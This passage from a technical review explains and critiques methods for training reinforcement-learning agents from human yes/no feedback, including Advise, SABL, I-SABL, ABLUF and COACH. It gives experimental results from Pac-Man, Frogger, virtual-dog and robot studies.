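Each learning curve averages 500 runs of 300 episodes, where an episode is one play of the game. The scores below show how much more total reward the agent earned over the 300 episodes than Bayesian Q-learning without feedback, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of 0 means the feedback made no difference, and a negative score means it made the agent worse.

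| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Infrequent (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Inconsistent (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
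| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

(The paper's own table has the L and C values for the infrequent and inconsistent conditions the wrong way round. The values here follow its text and learning curves.)

Advise has the best score in six of the eight cases. Its advantage is clearest with ideal feedback, where it scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the next-best method, action biasing, scored 0.58 and 0.16. This is also the fairest comparison, because the researchers tuned the other methods' parameters for ideal feedback. They kept those settings for the other conditions but gave Advise the correct value of C each time. The results with imperfect feedback therefore combine the benefit of knowing C with the benefit of treating feedback as a label.

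Inconsistent feedback had little effect on Advise's performance. At C = 0.55 each label barely changes the weights, so the agent mostly relied on its own experience. Control sharing did far worse, with −2.87 in Pac-Man. The program labelled every action in this condition, which kept the influence parameter high, so the agent kept following labels that were only slightly more accurate than chance.

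In the moderate Pac-Man case, action biasing beat Advise by 0.25 to 0.13, and reward shaping also had a higher average than Advise. Griffith and colleagues explain that action biasing gives feedback more influence than is warranted. Here there were enough labels that this extra influence pushed the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops. Advise learned more slowly even though it weighted the evidence correctly according to its model, so correct weighting does not guarantee the fastest learning. In a shorter version of the paper, Griffith and colleagues describe Advise more cautiously as having "similar performance to the state of the art" and being more robust to noise.

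The researchers then varied the size of the human reward in action biasing. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 points per label improved learning when feedback was moderate. When feedback was inconsistent, the same reward lowered performance far below the baseline, and the best reward was 0, which means ignoring the trainer.

They also tried a larger version of Frogger, with a 6 × 6 grid, four cars and 33,360 states. They gave moderate feedback over 50,000 episodes and left every parameter unchanged. Advise still learned faster than the baseline, while the other three methods did about as well as they would have without feedback. Under those three methods' settings, a single label loses all its influence after 1,000 steps, and in a game this large the agent may not return to the same state by then. C needed no new setting for the larger game because it depends only on the trainer.

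All these tests used a lot of feedback. Even the infrequent condition had a label for one action in ten, while Cobot's users responded to about one in twenty. Erskine and colleagues list the amount of feedback Advise needs among its main limitations, and try to reduce that amount by asking for labels only where the agent is most uncertain about an action. They tested this with their four simulated trainers on a 5 × 5 Pac-Man game. The area under the learning curve, their measure of learning speed, was 547 without feedback, 632 when the agent asked about random actions and 661 when it asked about the most uncertain ones.

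The choice of questions made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. It mattered more in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the agent chose insulin doses. A simulated adult's blood glucose was in the healthy range 61 percent of the time without feedback, 80 percent with random questions and 89 percent with questions about uncertain actions.

### Does counting labels turn them into values?

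In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer disputed the central claim that Advise does not convert feedback into rewards or values. Advise subtracts the number of negative labels from the number of positive ones and calculates with the difference, which in the reviewer's opinion already turns the labels into values.

Griffith and colleagues replied that Δ is a value only in the sense that it helps estimate how likely an action is to be right. It is never a utility and never mixes with the utilities inside the reinforcement learner. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes methods that convert feedback into a single number from those, including Advise, that treat it as categorical.

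The formula offers a more precise answer. Taking the logarithm of the combined policy turns the product into a sum:

log π(s, a) = log π_R(s, a) + Δ(s, a) × log(C / (1 − C)) + constant

Each label adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so labels do become numbers in Advise. The sum resembles action biasing, which adds a multiple of the feedback to the estimated value Q̂, but the units differ. Action biasing requires the designer to decide how much a "right" is worth in environmental reward, because Q̂ is measured in that reward. In Advise both terms are logarithms of probabilities and C sets the size of the feedback term, so the designer doesn't have to convert labels into reward.

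Action biasing and Advise respond differently when the scale of the environmental reward changes. In the earlier example of action biasing, a label worth 10 points raised "left" from 3 to 13, ahead of "right" at 5. If every environmental reward is multiplied by ten, the values become 30 and 50. "Left" then scores 40 with the label, so the dog goes right, although neither the task nor the trainer has changed. Under Advise, provided that the agent's initial beliefs are rescaled too, the label has the same effect as before, because rescaling the rewards doesn't change the probability that "left" is best.

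This answer works only if π_R really is the probability that each action is best. Cederborg and colleagues and Sahni and colleagues instead combined policy shaping with ordinary Q-learning and Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the agent prefers actions with higher values. Putting this policy into the one-correct-action formula gives

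π(s, a) ∝ exp( [Q(s, a) + τ × Δ(s, a) × ln(C / (1 − C))] / τ )

The expression in square brackets is a score like the one action biasing uses, with each label worth τ × ln(C / (1 − C)) points. With C = 0.8 and the temperature of 1.5 that Cederborg and colleagues chose, a label is worth about 2.1 points. The method therefore has an exchange rate again, which the designer sets by choosing the temperature. The reviewer's objection is largely correct for this version.

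The same reviewer objected that multiplying the two policies weights them equally even if one is less reliable, and suggested using C to correct for this. Griffith and colleagues replied that C already does so, because an unreliable trainer produces a nearly even feedback policy, and multiplying by nearly equal numbers changes little. At the junction, lowering C from 0.8 to 0.55 reduces the final probability of "left" from 0.88 to 0.30, close to the 0.20 from the dog's own experience. Their reply fully resolves the objection as long as C is accurate.

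The reviewer also questioned whether the improvement justified so much information from the trainer, since a program that knows the right action in every state could demonstrate it and give the agent a very good starting policy. Griffith and colleagues replied that criticising can be easier than demonstrating, and that people may know what to do in only some states. But the simulated trainer knew the right action in every state, and the experiments did not compare Advise with learning from demonstrations.

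Another reviewer described a trainer whose standards change. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a psychologist first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that the early labels would guide the rat's exploration, and that it would learn the right behaviour from its own experience of reward once the trainer's feedback subsided.

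That reply relies on environmental reward, but an agent that learns only from the trainer has no other signal to correct the early labels. If ten positive labels have accumulated for standing near the chain, Advise needs ten negative ones to cancel them. The psychologist in the example gives none and just stops rewarding the behaviour, which leaves the labels in place because Advise ignores the absence of feedback.

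## Feedback as a message that depends on the trainer's strategy

Many dog trainers give a treat for a correct action and do nothing after a wrong one, so their dogs can learn from a missing treat. An agent running Advise can't learn from silence, because Advise assumes that the trainer is equally likely to stay silent after correct and incorrect actions. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) dropped this assumption in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. They treat feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy, that is, when the trainer tends to press a button and when they tend to stay silent. They distinguish four strategies.

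| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Usually a positive label | Usually a negative label | Little or nothing |
| Reward-focused | Usually a positive label | Usually silence | The action was incorrect |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually a negative label | The action was correct |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | Little or nothing |

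Most of the trainers in their user studies were balanced or reward-focused.

Silence is hard to interpret for a learner that treats feedback as reward. If labels count as +1 and −1, the obvious score for silence is 0. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that the agent has no way to interpret this 0. It could keep the action, since 0 is better than −1, or try a different one, since another might earn +1. The right choice depends on the trainer, and the 0 carries no information about the trainer.

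### The probability of each response

In the model, the trainer responds to an action in two steps. The trainer first judges whether the action agrees with the target policy, and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then decides whether to press a button:

- After an action judged correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a positive label.
- After an action judged incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a negative label.

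The pair (μ+, μ−) is the trainer's strategy. For example, (0.1, 0.1) is balanced, (0.1, 0.9) is reward-focused and (0.9, 0.1) is punishment-focused. The likelihood of each response is the product of the probabilities of the two steps.

| Response | If the action is correct | If the action is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Negative label | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
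| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

The probability of silence after a correct action has two terms because the trainer may say nothing after judging the action correctly or after misjudging it.

Dividing the middle column by the right-hand one gives the likelihood ratio for each response. For a positive label, 1 − μ+ cancels, leaving (1 − ε)/ε. For a negative label, 1 − μ− cancels, leaving ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.2, a positive label multiplies the odds that an action is correct by 4, and a negative label divides them by 4. The trainer's strategy affects how often labels arrive, but not how much each label changes these odds.

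Nothing cancels in the ratio for silence:

silence ratio = [(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−] / [εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−]

If μ+ and μ− both equal μ, the ratio is 1 and silence provides no evidence. The labels alone then give the formula that Griffith and colleagues use for a single correct action, with C = 1 − ε and their likelihood of feedback, L, equal to 1 − μ. Advise's model of the trainer is therefore the special case in which the trainer is equally likely to respond to good and bad actions.

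At the other extreme, if the trainer praises every action that seems correct (μ+ = 0), silence can follow only an action that seemed incorrect. The ratio is then ε/(1 − ε), the same as for a negative label. If the trainer instead criticises every action that seems incorrect (μ− = 0), silence counts as much as a positive label. For all other strategies, the ratio lies between these two values.

At the junction, the labels gave weights of 16 for "left", 0.25 for "ahead" and 1 for "right". Suppose the dog went right once and the trainer stayed silent. With ε = 0.2, the effect of that silence depends on the trainer's strategy.

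| Strategy (μ+, μ−) | Silence ratio | Weight of "right" | Probability of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) | 0.26 / 0.74 = 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1) | 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85 | 2.85 | 0.15 |

The same silence makes "right" about seven times as probable under a punishment-focused strategy as under a reward-focused one.

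The model also helps when the psychologist stops feeding the rat for standing near a chain and starts to expect more. Advise needed ten negative labels to cancel ten positive ones. With the values above, an agent that treats the psychologist as reward-focused needs about thirteen silences to cancel them.

### SABL

Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) applies these likelihoods directly. The designer gives it values for ε, μ+ and μ−. For each state, it stores the probability that each action is the correct one. It starts with equal probabilities and then repeats four steps.

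1. It observes the state and takes the action with the highest probability.
2. It waits for a positive label, a negative label or silence.
3. For every possible action, it multiplies the stored probability by the likelihood of that response if that action were the correct one.
4. It rescales the probabilities in that state so that they add up to 1.

SABL receives no environmental reward and never acts at random to explore. If the most probable action is wrong, the trainer's responses lower its probability until another action becomes more probable.

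If the trainer presses several buttons after one action, SABL uses only the last press, so the trainer can immediately correct a mistaken one. It also ignores degrees of approval, which Loftin and colleagues accept as a limitation compared with numerical reward. They suggest that a future version could treat strong feedback as more certain, since a trainer is less likely to say "Great!" by mistake than "good". But they doubt that strength always reflects how good the action was, because a trainer might press harder or more often out of frustration.

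A designer could try to give a reward-based learner the same knowledge by choosing a better value for silence, such as +0.5 for a punishment-focused trainer. Loftin and colleagues explain why this can fail. Suppose "left" is correct and earns one positive label, for an average reward of 1. The trainer then stays silent each time the dog goes left, and the average falls towards 0.5. If "ahead" once received a positive label by mistake, its average is still 1, so the dog abandons the correct action. Under SABL, each silence after "left" instead raises the estimated probability that "left" is correct.

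SABL's weakness is that the designer must specify the trainer's strategy. A designer who is unsure of it can set μ+ = μ−, which prevents the agent from misinterpreting silence but also from learning anything from it.

### I-SABL

Inferring SABL, or I-SABL, learns the trainer's strategy from their responses. In states where labels have already shown which action is correct, the agent can check whether the trainer tends to stay silent after correct or incorrect actions. It can then use this to interpret silence in states where it has received little other feedback.

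Ideally, the agent would consider every possible policy together with every possible strategy. This is rarely practical, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. I-SABL therefore uses expectation maximisation, a standard method for problems with a hidden variable, which here is the strategy. The method alternates between estimating the strategy and improving the policy:

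1. The agent starts with a random policy λ as its guess at the target policy.
2. It assumes that λ is correct and computes p(h | μ+, μ−, λ), the probability of the whole history *h* of actions and responses, for every strategy.
3. From these probabilities it computes a weight α for labels and a weight β for silence.
4. In each state, it picks the action with the highest score, which is α × (positive labels − negative labels) + β × silences.
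5. It takes these actions as its new λ and returns to step 2, until λ stops changing.

The agent runs this procedure after every response and then follows the resulting policy. It handles each state separately in step 4, so it never has to list all the policies. Like expectation maximisation in general, the procedure can settle on a policy that is not the best overall.

The two weights are

α = ln[(1 − ε)/ε] × ∫∫ p(h | μ+, μ−, λ) dμ+ dμ−

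β = ∫∫ p(h | μ+, μ−, λ) × ln(silence ratio) dμ+ dμ−

where both integrals run from 0 to 1, because I-SABL treats all strategies as equally likely beforehand.

Dividing both weights by the integral in α makes them easier to interpret without changing which action scores highest. Each label then has a weight of ln[(1 − ε)/ε], or 1.39 when ε = 0.2. The weight of each silence is the average logarithm of the silence ratio, where strategies that explain the history better count for more. If the history strongly indicates a reward-focused trainer with (0.1, 0.9), a silence has a weight of −1.05, about three quarters that of a negative label.

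Before any responses arrive, silence counts for exactly 0 in I-SABL, as it does in Advise. This is because every strategy has a mirror image with μ+ and μ− swapped, and the two silence ratios are reciprocals, so their logarithms cancel.

Silence after a single action cannot change this view by itself, because it fits a correct action and a punishment-focused trainer exactly as well as an incorrect action and a reward-focused trainer. The agent needs labels to tell these two cases apart.

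To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the trainer has one of the three strategies in the junction table, each equally likely at first. The record at the junction is now two positive labels on "left", one negative label on "ahead" and one silence after "right". By Bayes' rule, the trainer is balanced with probability 55 percent, reward-focused with probability 43 percent and punishment-focused with probability 2 percent. The last is improbable because a punishment-focused trainer would rarely press the positive button twice. Averaging over the three strategies gives "right" a probability of 0.04.

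Suppose the dog then goes to another junction and twice makes a turn it already knows is wrong, and the trainer stays silent both times. The probability that the trainer is reward-focused rises to 0.97. The probability of "right" at the first junction falls to 0.02, although the dog has not been back there.

### Tests with volunteers

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms on the task with the dog and the rats, where the dog must learn which way to run in each of twelve situations. They recruited university students and amateur dog trainers. Each volunteer trained several dogs, which started from scratch and learned with different algorithms. The volunteers stopped training a dog when it seemed to have learned the task or seemed unable to learn it.

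The first study compared SABL with two learners that treat feedback as reward. Both keep an average of the +1 and −1 scores for each action in each situation and choose the action with the highest average. One, called M−0, ignores silence, as TAMER does. The other, M+0, counts silence as a reward of 0, as Cobot did.

Of the 126 participants, 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 percent for M−0 and 19 percent for M+0. It also needed significantly fewer steps to get 75 percent and 100 percent of the situations right, but the difference was not significant at 50 percent.

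In this study, SABL ignored silence just as M−0 did, because the researchers had set it to assume a balanced trainer with μ+ = μ− = 0.1. The two differed in how they used the labels, so the result is not evidence for interpreting silence as feedback.

Part of the gap may come from averaging. Suppose the correct action receives one negative label by mistake, so that its average is −1. An incorrect action with ten negative labels also has an average of −1, so the averages give the learner no reason to prefer the correct action. SABL counts labels, so it distinguishes one negative label from ten, as would a learner that added up the rewards. TAMER itself moves its prediction only part of the way towards each new signal, so repeated criticism keeps lowering the prediction for some time. The study therefore shows that SABL beat two simple reward-based learners, but not that labels are better than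 rewards in general.

The second study, with volunteers from dog-training forums, tested whether inferring the strategy helps by comparing I-SABL with the same balanced version of SABL. Of its 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50 percent of sessions and SABL in 23 percent. The two algorithms were about equally fast up to 75 percent correct, after which I-SABL was faster. This is the pattern to expect if the agent has to collect labels in some situations before it can interpret silence in others.

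SABL's success rate fell from 53 percent in the first study to 23 percent in the second. Loftin and colleagues attribute its slower learning to the volunteers. Experienced dog trainers were more likely to be reward-focused, so they gave fewer labels and more of the silence that SABL ignored.

I-SABL was never compared directly with M−0 and M+0. Its 50 percent comes from a different group of trainers than their 17 and 19 percent. Loftin and colleagues expect that the reward-based learners would also have done worse with the second group, but acknowledge that their data cannot show whether this is true.

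The samples were also small. Only 51 people in the first study and 18 in the second trained two or more dogs, which leaves few within-person comparisons. The statistical tests treated the sessions as unpaired.

### Simulated trainers

To see where I-SABL's advantage came from, Loftin and colleagues replaced the volunteers with a program that picked a target policy at random and generated feedback from the model. They varied the number of situations from 2 to 20, the number of actions from 2 to 4, and μ+ and μ− from 0 to 0.8. Both learners used the trainer's true error rate of 0.2, and SABL again assumed a balanced strategy.

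The learners acted at random in these tests and only updated an estimate of the target policy, so any difference between the algorithms came from how well they interpreted the responses, not from which actions they chose. I-SABL's lead over SABL grew as the difference between μ+ and μ− increased. When μ+ and μ− were equal, I-SABL did about as well as SABL, so trying to infer the strategy did little harm to performance even when silence carried no information.

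The simulated trainer followed the model exactly, so these tests measure how much the method can gain when its assumptions hold. They are not evidence that people follow the model.

### Sequential tasks

SABL and I-SABL as described so far learn each state separately, so in a grid with hundreds of cells, the trainer would have to teach the right move in every cell.

Loftin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the trainer is teaching the best policy for some goal on a known list. Their grid had 15 × 15 cells, with 48 possible goal cells and two types of obstacle. The trainer might want the agent to avoid neither type, either one, or both, which gives 48 × 4 = 192 candidate policies. The program finds each policy in advance by solving a Markov decision process with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −100 for entering a forbidden obstacle. It uses these rewards only to compute the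 policies and never gives them to the agent.

The agent then stores one probability for each candidate. When the trainer responds to a move, the agent multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of that response, treating the move as correct if it matches that candidate. One response therefore provides evidence about the whole grid. If the trainer approves of a step north, all the goals to the north become more probable, and the agent's behaviour improves in cells it has never visited.

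I-SABL pairs each of the 192 policies with each of three trainer strategies (balanced, reward-focused and punishment-focused) and updates the probability of all 576 combinations by Bayes' rule. With so few combinations, it does not need expectation maximisation.

The trainer was again a program, with an error rate of 0.05. The table shows the average number of steps before the agent identified the right policy as the most probable, with the average number of labels the trainer gave in brackets.

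| Trainer's strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 (39) | 47 (41) | 67 (60) | 66 (58) |
| Reward-focused | 69 (54) | 153 (71) | 65 (51) | Failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 (15) | 191 (37) | Failed | 51 (11) |

"Failed" means the agent did not learn the right policy in most runs. The 95 percent confidence intervals range from about ±9 to ±28 steps, so small differences in the table mean little.

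Ignoring silence slowed learning, as the column for SABL assuming balanced shows. With a reward-focused trainer, this version needed 153 steps and I-SABL needed 69. With a punishment-focused trainer, this version needed 191 and I-SABL needed 76. I-SABL came close to the version of SABL that had the correct strategy from the start, though it needed about 50% more steps than that version when the trainer was punishment-focused.

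Both failures happened when SABL assumed the opposite of the trainer's real strategy. For example, a reward-focused trainer stays silent after 86 percent of incorrect moves. With ε = 0.05, an agent that assumes a punishment-focused trainer treats each silence as evidence, by about 6 to 1, that the move was correct. If it is pursuing the wrong goal, it becomes more confident in that goal. The trainer's occasional negative labels count against the move by 19 to 1, but they follow fewer than one incorrect move in ten, too few to outweigh the silences.

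The wrong assumption did much less harm when the trainer was balanced. Such a trainer responds to nine moves in ten, and SABL interprets labels the same way whatever strategy it assumes.

I-SABL needed the fewest labels from punishment-focused trainers, only 15 compared with 54 from reward-focused trainers. As the agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so punishment-focused trainers punish it less often. The agent keeps learning because it interprets their silence as approval.

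### Teaching goals to a dog in a house

In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues tried goal-directed SABL with people. Their version drops the assumption that each state has a single correct action, and counts a move as correct if it is one of the best for the trainer's goal. The single-action assumption would fit poorly in a house, where several routes to a room may be equally short.

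Thirty paid online workers taught a virtual dog to carry out three commands, twice each, in a simulated house with coloured rooms. The workers could not demonstrate the task and could teach only with the two buttons. The dog learned the right behaviour in 90 percent of the 180 tasks, ranging from 98 percent for "move to the yellow room" to 82 percent for "move the blue chair to the purple room". Two thirds of the workers succeeded in all six of their tasks, although most of them gave no feedback after most of the dog's moves.

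The study had no other learner for comparison, so it shows that the method works with untrained people but not that it works better than the alternatives. The dog did worst, at 78 percent, when it took small steps in quick succession, although the differences between speeds were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Peng and colleagues suggest that a worker might press the negative button twice for one bad move. The first press would make the dog plan a different move, and the second would arrive before the dog could carry it out, so SABL could count the second press against the wrong move. TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions to account for delayed feedback, but SABL has no model of delay.

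Goal-directed SABL can also use language commands. In an earlier test that Peng and colleagues describe, one of the researchers trained an agent on seven commands. A language model of the time turned each command into probabilities for the possible tasks, and SABL started from those probabilities. What SABL learned from the feedback then improved the language model. The agent needed less feedback as training went on. After training, it correctly carried out "take the purple chair to the green room", although none of its training commands had mentioned a purple chair.

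### Actions that are nearly right

SABL treats every action as either correct or incorrect, so a dog that runs to a spot just beside the rat counts as being as wrong as one that runs the other way. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, object that trainers often praise an action that is close to the best one, especially when they are unsure which action is best.

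Their model replaces the sharp distinction with a bell curve. If *a* is the agent's action and *a\** is the one the trainer prefers, then

P(positive label) = m₊ × exp(−(a − a\*)² / 2σ²)

P(negative label) ≈ m₋ × [1 − exp(−(a − a\*)² / 2σ²)]

where m₊ and m₋ are the highest probabilities of each label, and σ describes how tolerant the trainer is. The rest of the probability goes to silence. With σ = 1, an action one place away from the best is 61 percent as likely to earn praise as the best action, and an action two places away is 14 percent as likely. Their algorithm, ABLUF (Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback), infers the preferred actions in much the same way as I-SABL and estimates σ as it goes.

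Two experiments with 40 people each compared ABLUF with I-SABL. In one, a dog had to choose among six points on the edge where a rat would appear. In the other, students taught a lamp which of ten brightness levels they preferred for reading, watching videos and talking. The lamp needed an average of 6.0 steps per activity with ABLUF and 8.2 with I-SABL. ABLUF was significantly better in both experiments.

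Both tasks suited ABLUF because their actions can be ordered along a line and the algorithm was given that order. I-SABL had no such information, so it had to learn about each brightness level separately. The bell curve would not help with "left", "ahead" and "right" at a junction unless the trainer regards some of these as closer to each other than others.

The lamp experiment also came close to making the comparison missing from the earlier studies. It included UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm, which scored positive labels as +1, negative labels as −1 and silence as 0. UCB needed 14.7 steps per activity, compared with 8.2 for I-SABL. Part of the difference arises because UCB deliberately tries actions it has rarely used, and there were ten actions to try. The result is therefore evidence that I-SABL learns faster than one reward-based learner, but not that it learns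 faster than one like TAMER, which explores only when the trainer disapproves.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, introduced degrees of correctness in another way. In their Advantage-SABL, or A-SABL, the trainer's response depends on how much better the action is than a random choice:

P(positive label) = (1 − μ+) × [(1 − 2ε) × S(κδ) + ε]

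P(negative label) = (1 − μ−) × [(1 − 2ε) × S(−κδ) + ε]

Here δ is the action's Q-value minus the average Q-value of all the actions in that state. The function S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and κ controls how steeply the response changes with δ. The first formula approaches SABL's (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) for a very good action, where S is close to 1, and SABL's ε(1 − μ+) for a very bad one, where S is close to 0.

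At the junction, δ is +3 for "left", −3 for "ahead" and 0 for "right", the same as the advantages for a dog that picks at random. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the bracketed part of the first formula is 0.77 for "left", 0.23 for "ahead" and 0.50 for "right". A trainer who always responded would therefore be equally likely to praise or criticise "right", which is better than one alternative and worse than the other. The comparison is always with a random choice, so these probabilities do not depend on the dog's current behaviour.

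A-SABL also works without the list of candidate goals. The agent gives each state an adjustable cost, computes the Q-values these costs imply, and changes the costs to make the trainer's responses more probable. This makes the method more flexible, but the agent must learn far more than which of 192 policies is right. In simulations by Loftin and colleagues, learning from feedback alone was so inefficient that they evaluated their method only with demonstrations, or with demonstrations and feedback together.

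## Feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour

A-SABL compares each action with a random choice. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that trainers compare an action with what the learner usually does, and so can praise it in a poor learner but criticise it in a good one.

Advise and SABL both exclude this possibility. In Advise, the trainer is equally likely to give positive feedback for a correct action whether the dog has taken it once or a hundred times. SABL's error rate and silence probabilities are also fixed.

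Earlier studies had suggested that feedback depends on the learner's current policy. Trainers often give less feedback as the learner improves, as Cobot's most dedicated users did. This would happen if people praise improvement, but also if they get tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for a change in the sign of feedback, which fatigue would not explain.

### One step by three dogs

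Online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow goal cell as fast as possible without entering any green cells. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them each kind of behaviour. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

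After each step the dog took, the worker set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, with "Do Nothing" at 0. The dog made three scripted trips. On the first two, one group of workers saw bad behaviour, another saw alright behaviour and the third saw good behaviour. On the last trip, every group saw alright behaviour, and the researchers compared the feedback the groups gave for the first step of that trip.

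| First two trips | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Sign expected if trainers compare with past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (dog improves) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Positive |
| Alright (no change) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | About zero |
| Good (dog gets worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Negative |

The first group differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other.

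Advise cannot account for this with a single value of C. The step began a detour, so praising it counts as an error. At least half the workers in the first group praised it, so C for that group is 0.5 or below, but at least half the workers in each of the other groups criticised it.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the idea that feedback measures improvement. On average, criticism was harshest when the dog's behaviour had not changed. Perhaps these workers had already criticised the same step twice and the dog had ignored them. Workers whose dog improved may have been rewarding it for responding to their corrections. In both cases, feedback would depend on the learner's history, but not simply on how the step compared with its usual behaviour.

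The experiment also covered only a single step in one small grid, and workers were asked to give a judgement on a slider every time. The paper does not state how many workers took part. The result is enough to reject the assumption that past behaviour never matters, but it does not show how much harm that assumption does over a long training session.

### Later evidence

Bahrpeyma treats policy dependence as an established finding and cites the 2017 paper for it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to testing it again in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes, and pushed it by hand when they thought it was going wrong. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75 percent of trials for half the participants and 25 percent for the rest.

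Wang and colleagues report that people gave the competent robot less leeway than the incompetent one. People missed 2.8 percent of the competent robot's failures, compared with 11.3 percent of the incompetent robot's, and made more unnecessary corrections to the competent robot. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and give it more leeway. They suggest that people expect more of a competent robot, which fits the idea that trainers compare an action with the learner's usual behaviour.

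But the published figures contradict each other. Each person watched 64 trials, and the incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of them. If people missed 11.3 percent of those failures, then about a quarter of the trials they left uncorrected would have been failures, but the paper reports 4.1 percent. The figures roughly agree if the labels of the two conditions are swapped, but then people were more lenient with the competent robot. The error rates therefore cannot count as evidence for either view.

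Other recent studies bear on the question less directly:

- Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024), in *REACT*, filmed 72 people playing a video game with a robot that sometimes crossed the screen to help them. Their faces reacted less to this help in later games, though the novelty may simply have worn off.
- *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collected ratings from 50 people who watched agents learn. Nearly identical behaviour received very different ratings at different times, which could reflect changing standards or just noise.
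- Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, had 36 people score a robot's attempts at a card game. Two features of the current attempt explained 84 percent of the variation in an average person's scores, with no reference to earlier attempts. This counts somewhat against policy dependence, but the participants knew that the robot would not learn during the session, so they had less reason to reward progress.

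### The advantage as a model of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a dog can take three routes, worth 0 (through the green cells), 5 (the detour) and 10 (the shortest permitted route). As at the junction, no route leads back to the start, so these values are fixed. The table gives the predicted feedback for each route.

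| What the dog usually does | V | Green cells | Detour | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the green cells | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Always the detour | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Detour or shortest route, equally often | 7.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Always the shortest route | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Three patterns appear here that behaviour analysts, the psychologists who study how consequences change behaviour, recommend to trainers.

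With diminishing praise, feedback for the shortest route falls from +10 to 0 as the dog adopts it. The trainer can therefore gradually stop responding, and does not have to tell the agent when training is over.

When feedback is scaled to improvement over the learner's current behaviour, a dog that always walks through the green cells earns twice as much praise for trying the shortest route as for trying the detour.

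A dog that usually takes the worst route gets +5 for taking the detour, and one that usually takes the best route gets −5, so praise for the detour turns to criticism as the dog improves. The early praise guides the dog toward better behaviour before it has found the best route. In Advise, a trainer who judges actions by the target policy has nothing to praise until the dog tries the best route.

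MacGlashan and colleagues call this last pattern "policy shaping" and note that it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' method, Advise. The two conflict, because early praise for the detour is a wrong label under Advise.

Advantage feedback also removes an agent's incentive to repeat a loop of actions just to collect praise. In any state, the advantages of the actions average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each one, so a loop that the agent habitually follows earns no net praise on average.

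### The COACH update

COACH adjusts a policy directly. The policy π is a formula with parameters θ, and the aim is to change them so that the expected discounted reward ρ increases. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction of steepest increase:

∇ρ = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each parameter, and d(s) measures how often the current policy visits state *s*, with later visits discounted.

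The agent cannot add up every state and action, but it can estimate the sum from the ones it experiences. Replacing ∇π with π × (∇π/π) turns the inner sum into an average over the actions the agent takes. Each step then supplies one sample:

θ ← θ + α × Q(s, a) × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Subtracting a number v(s) from Q does not change the average, provided that it is the same for every action. The action probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0:

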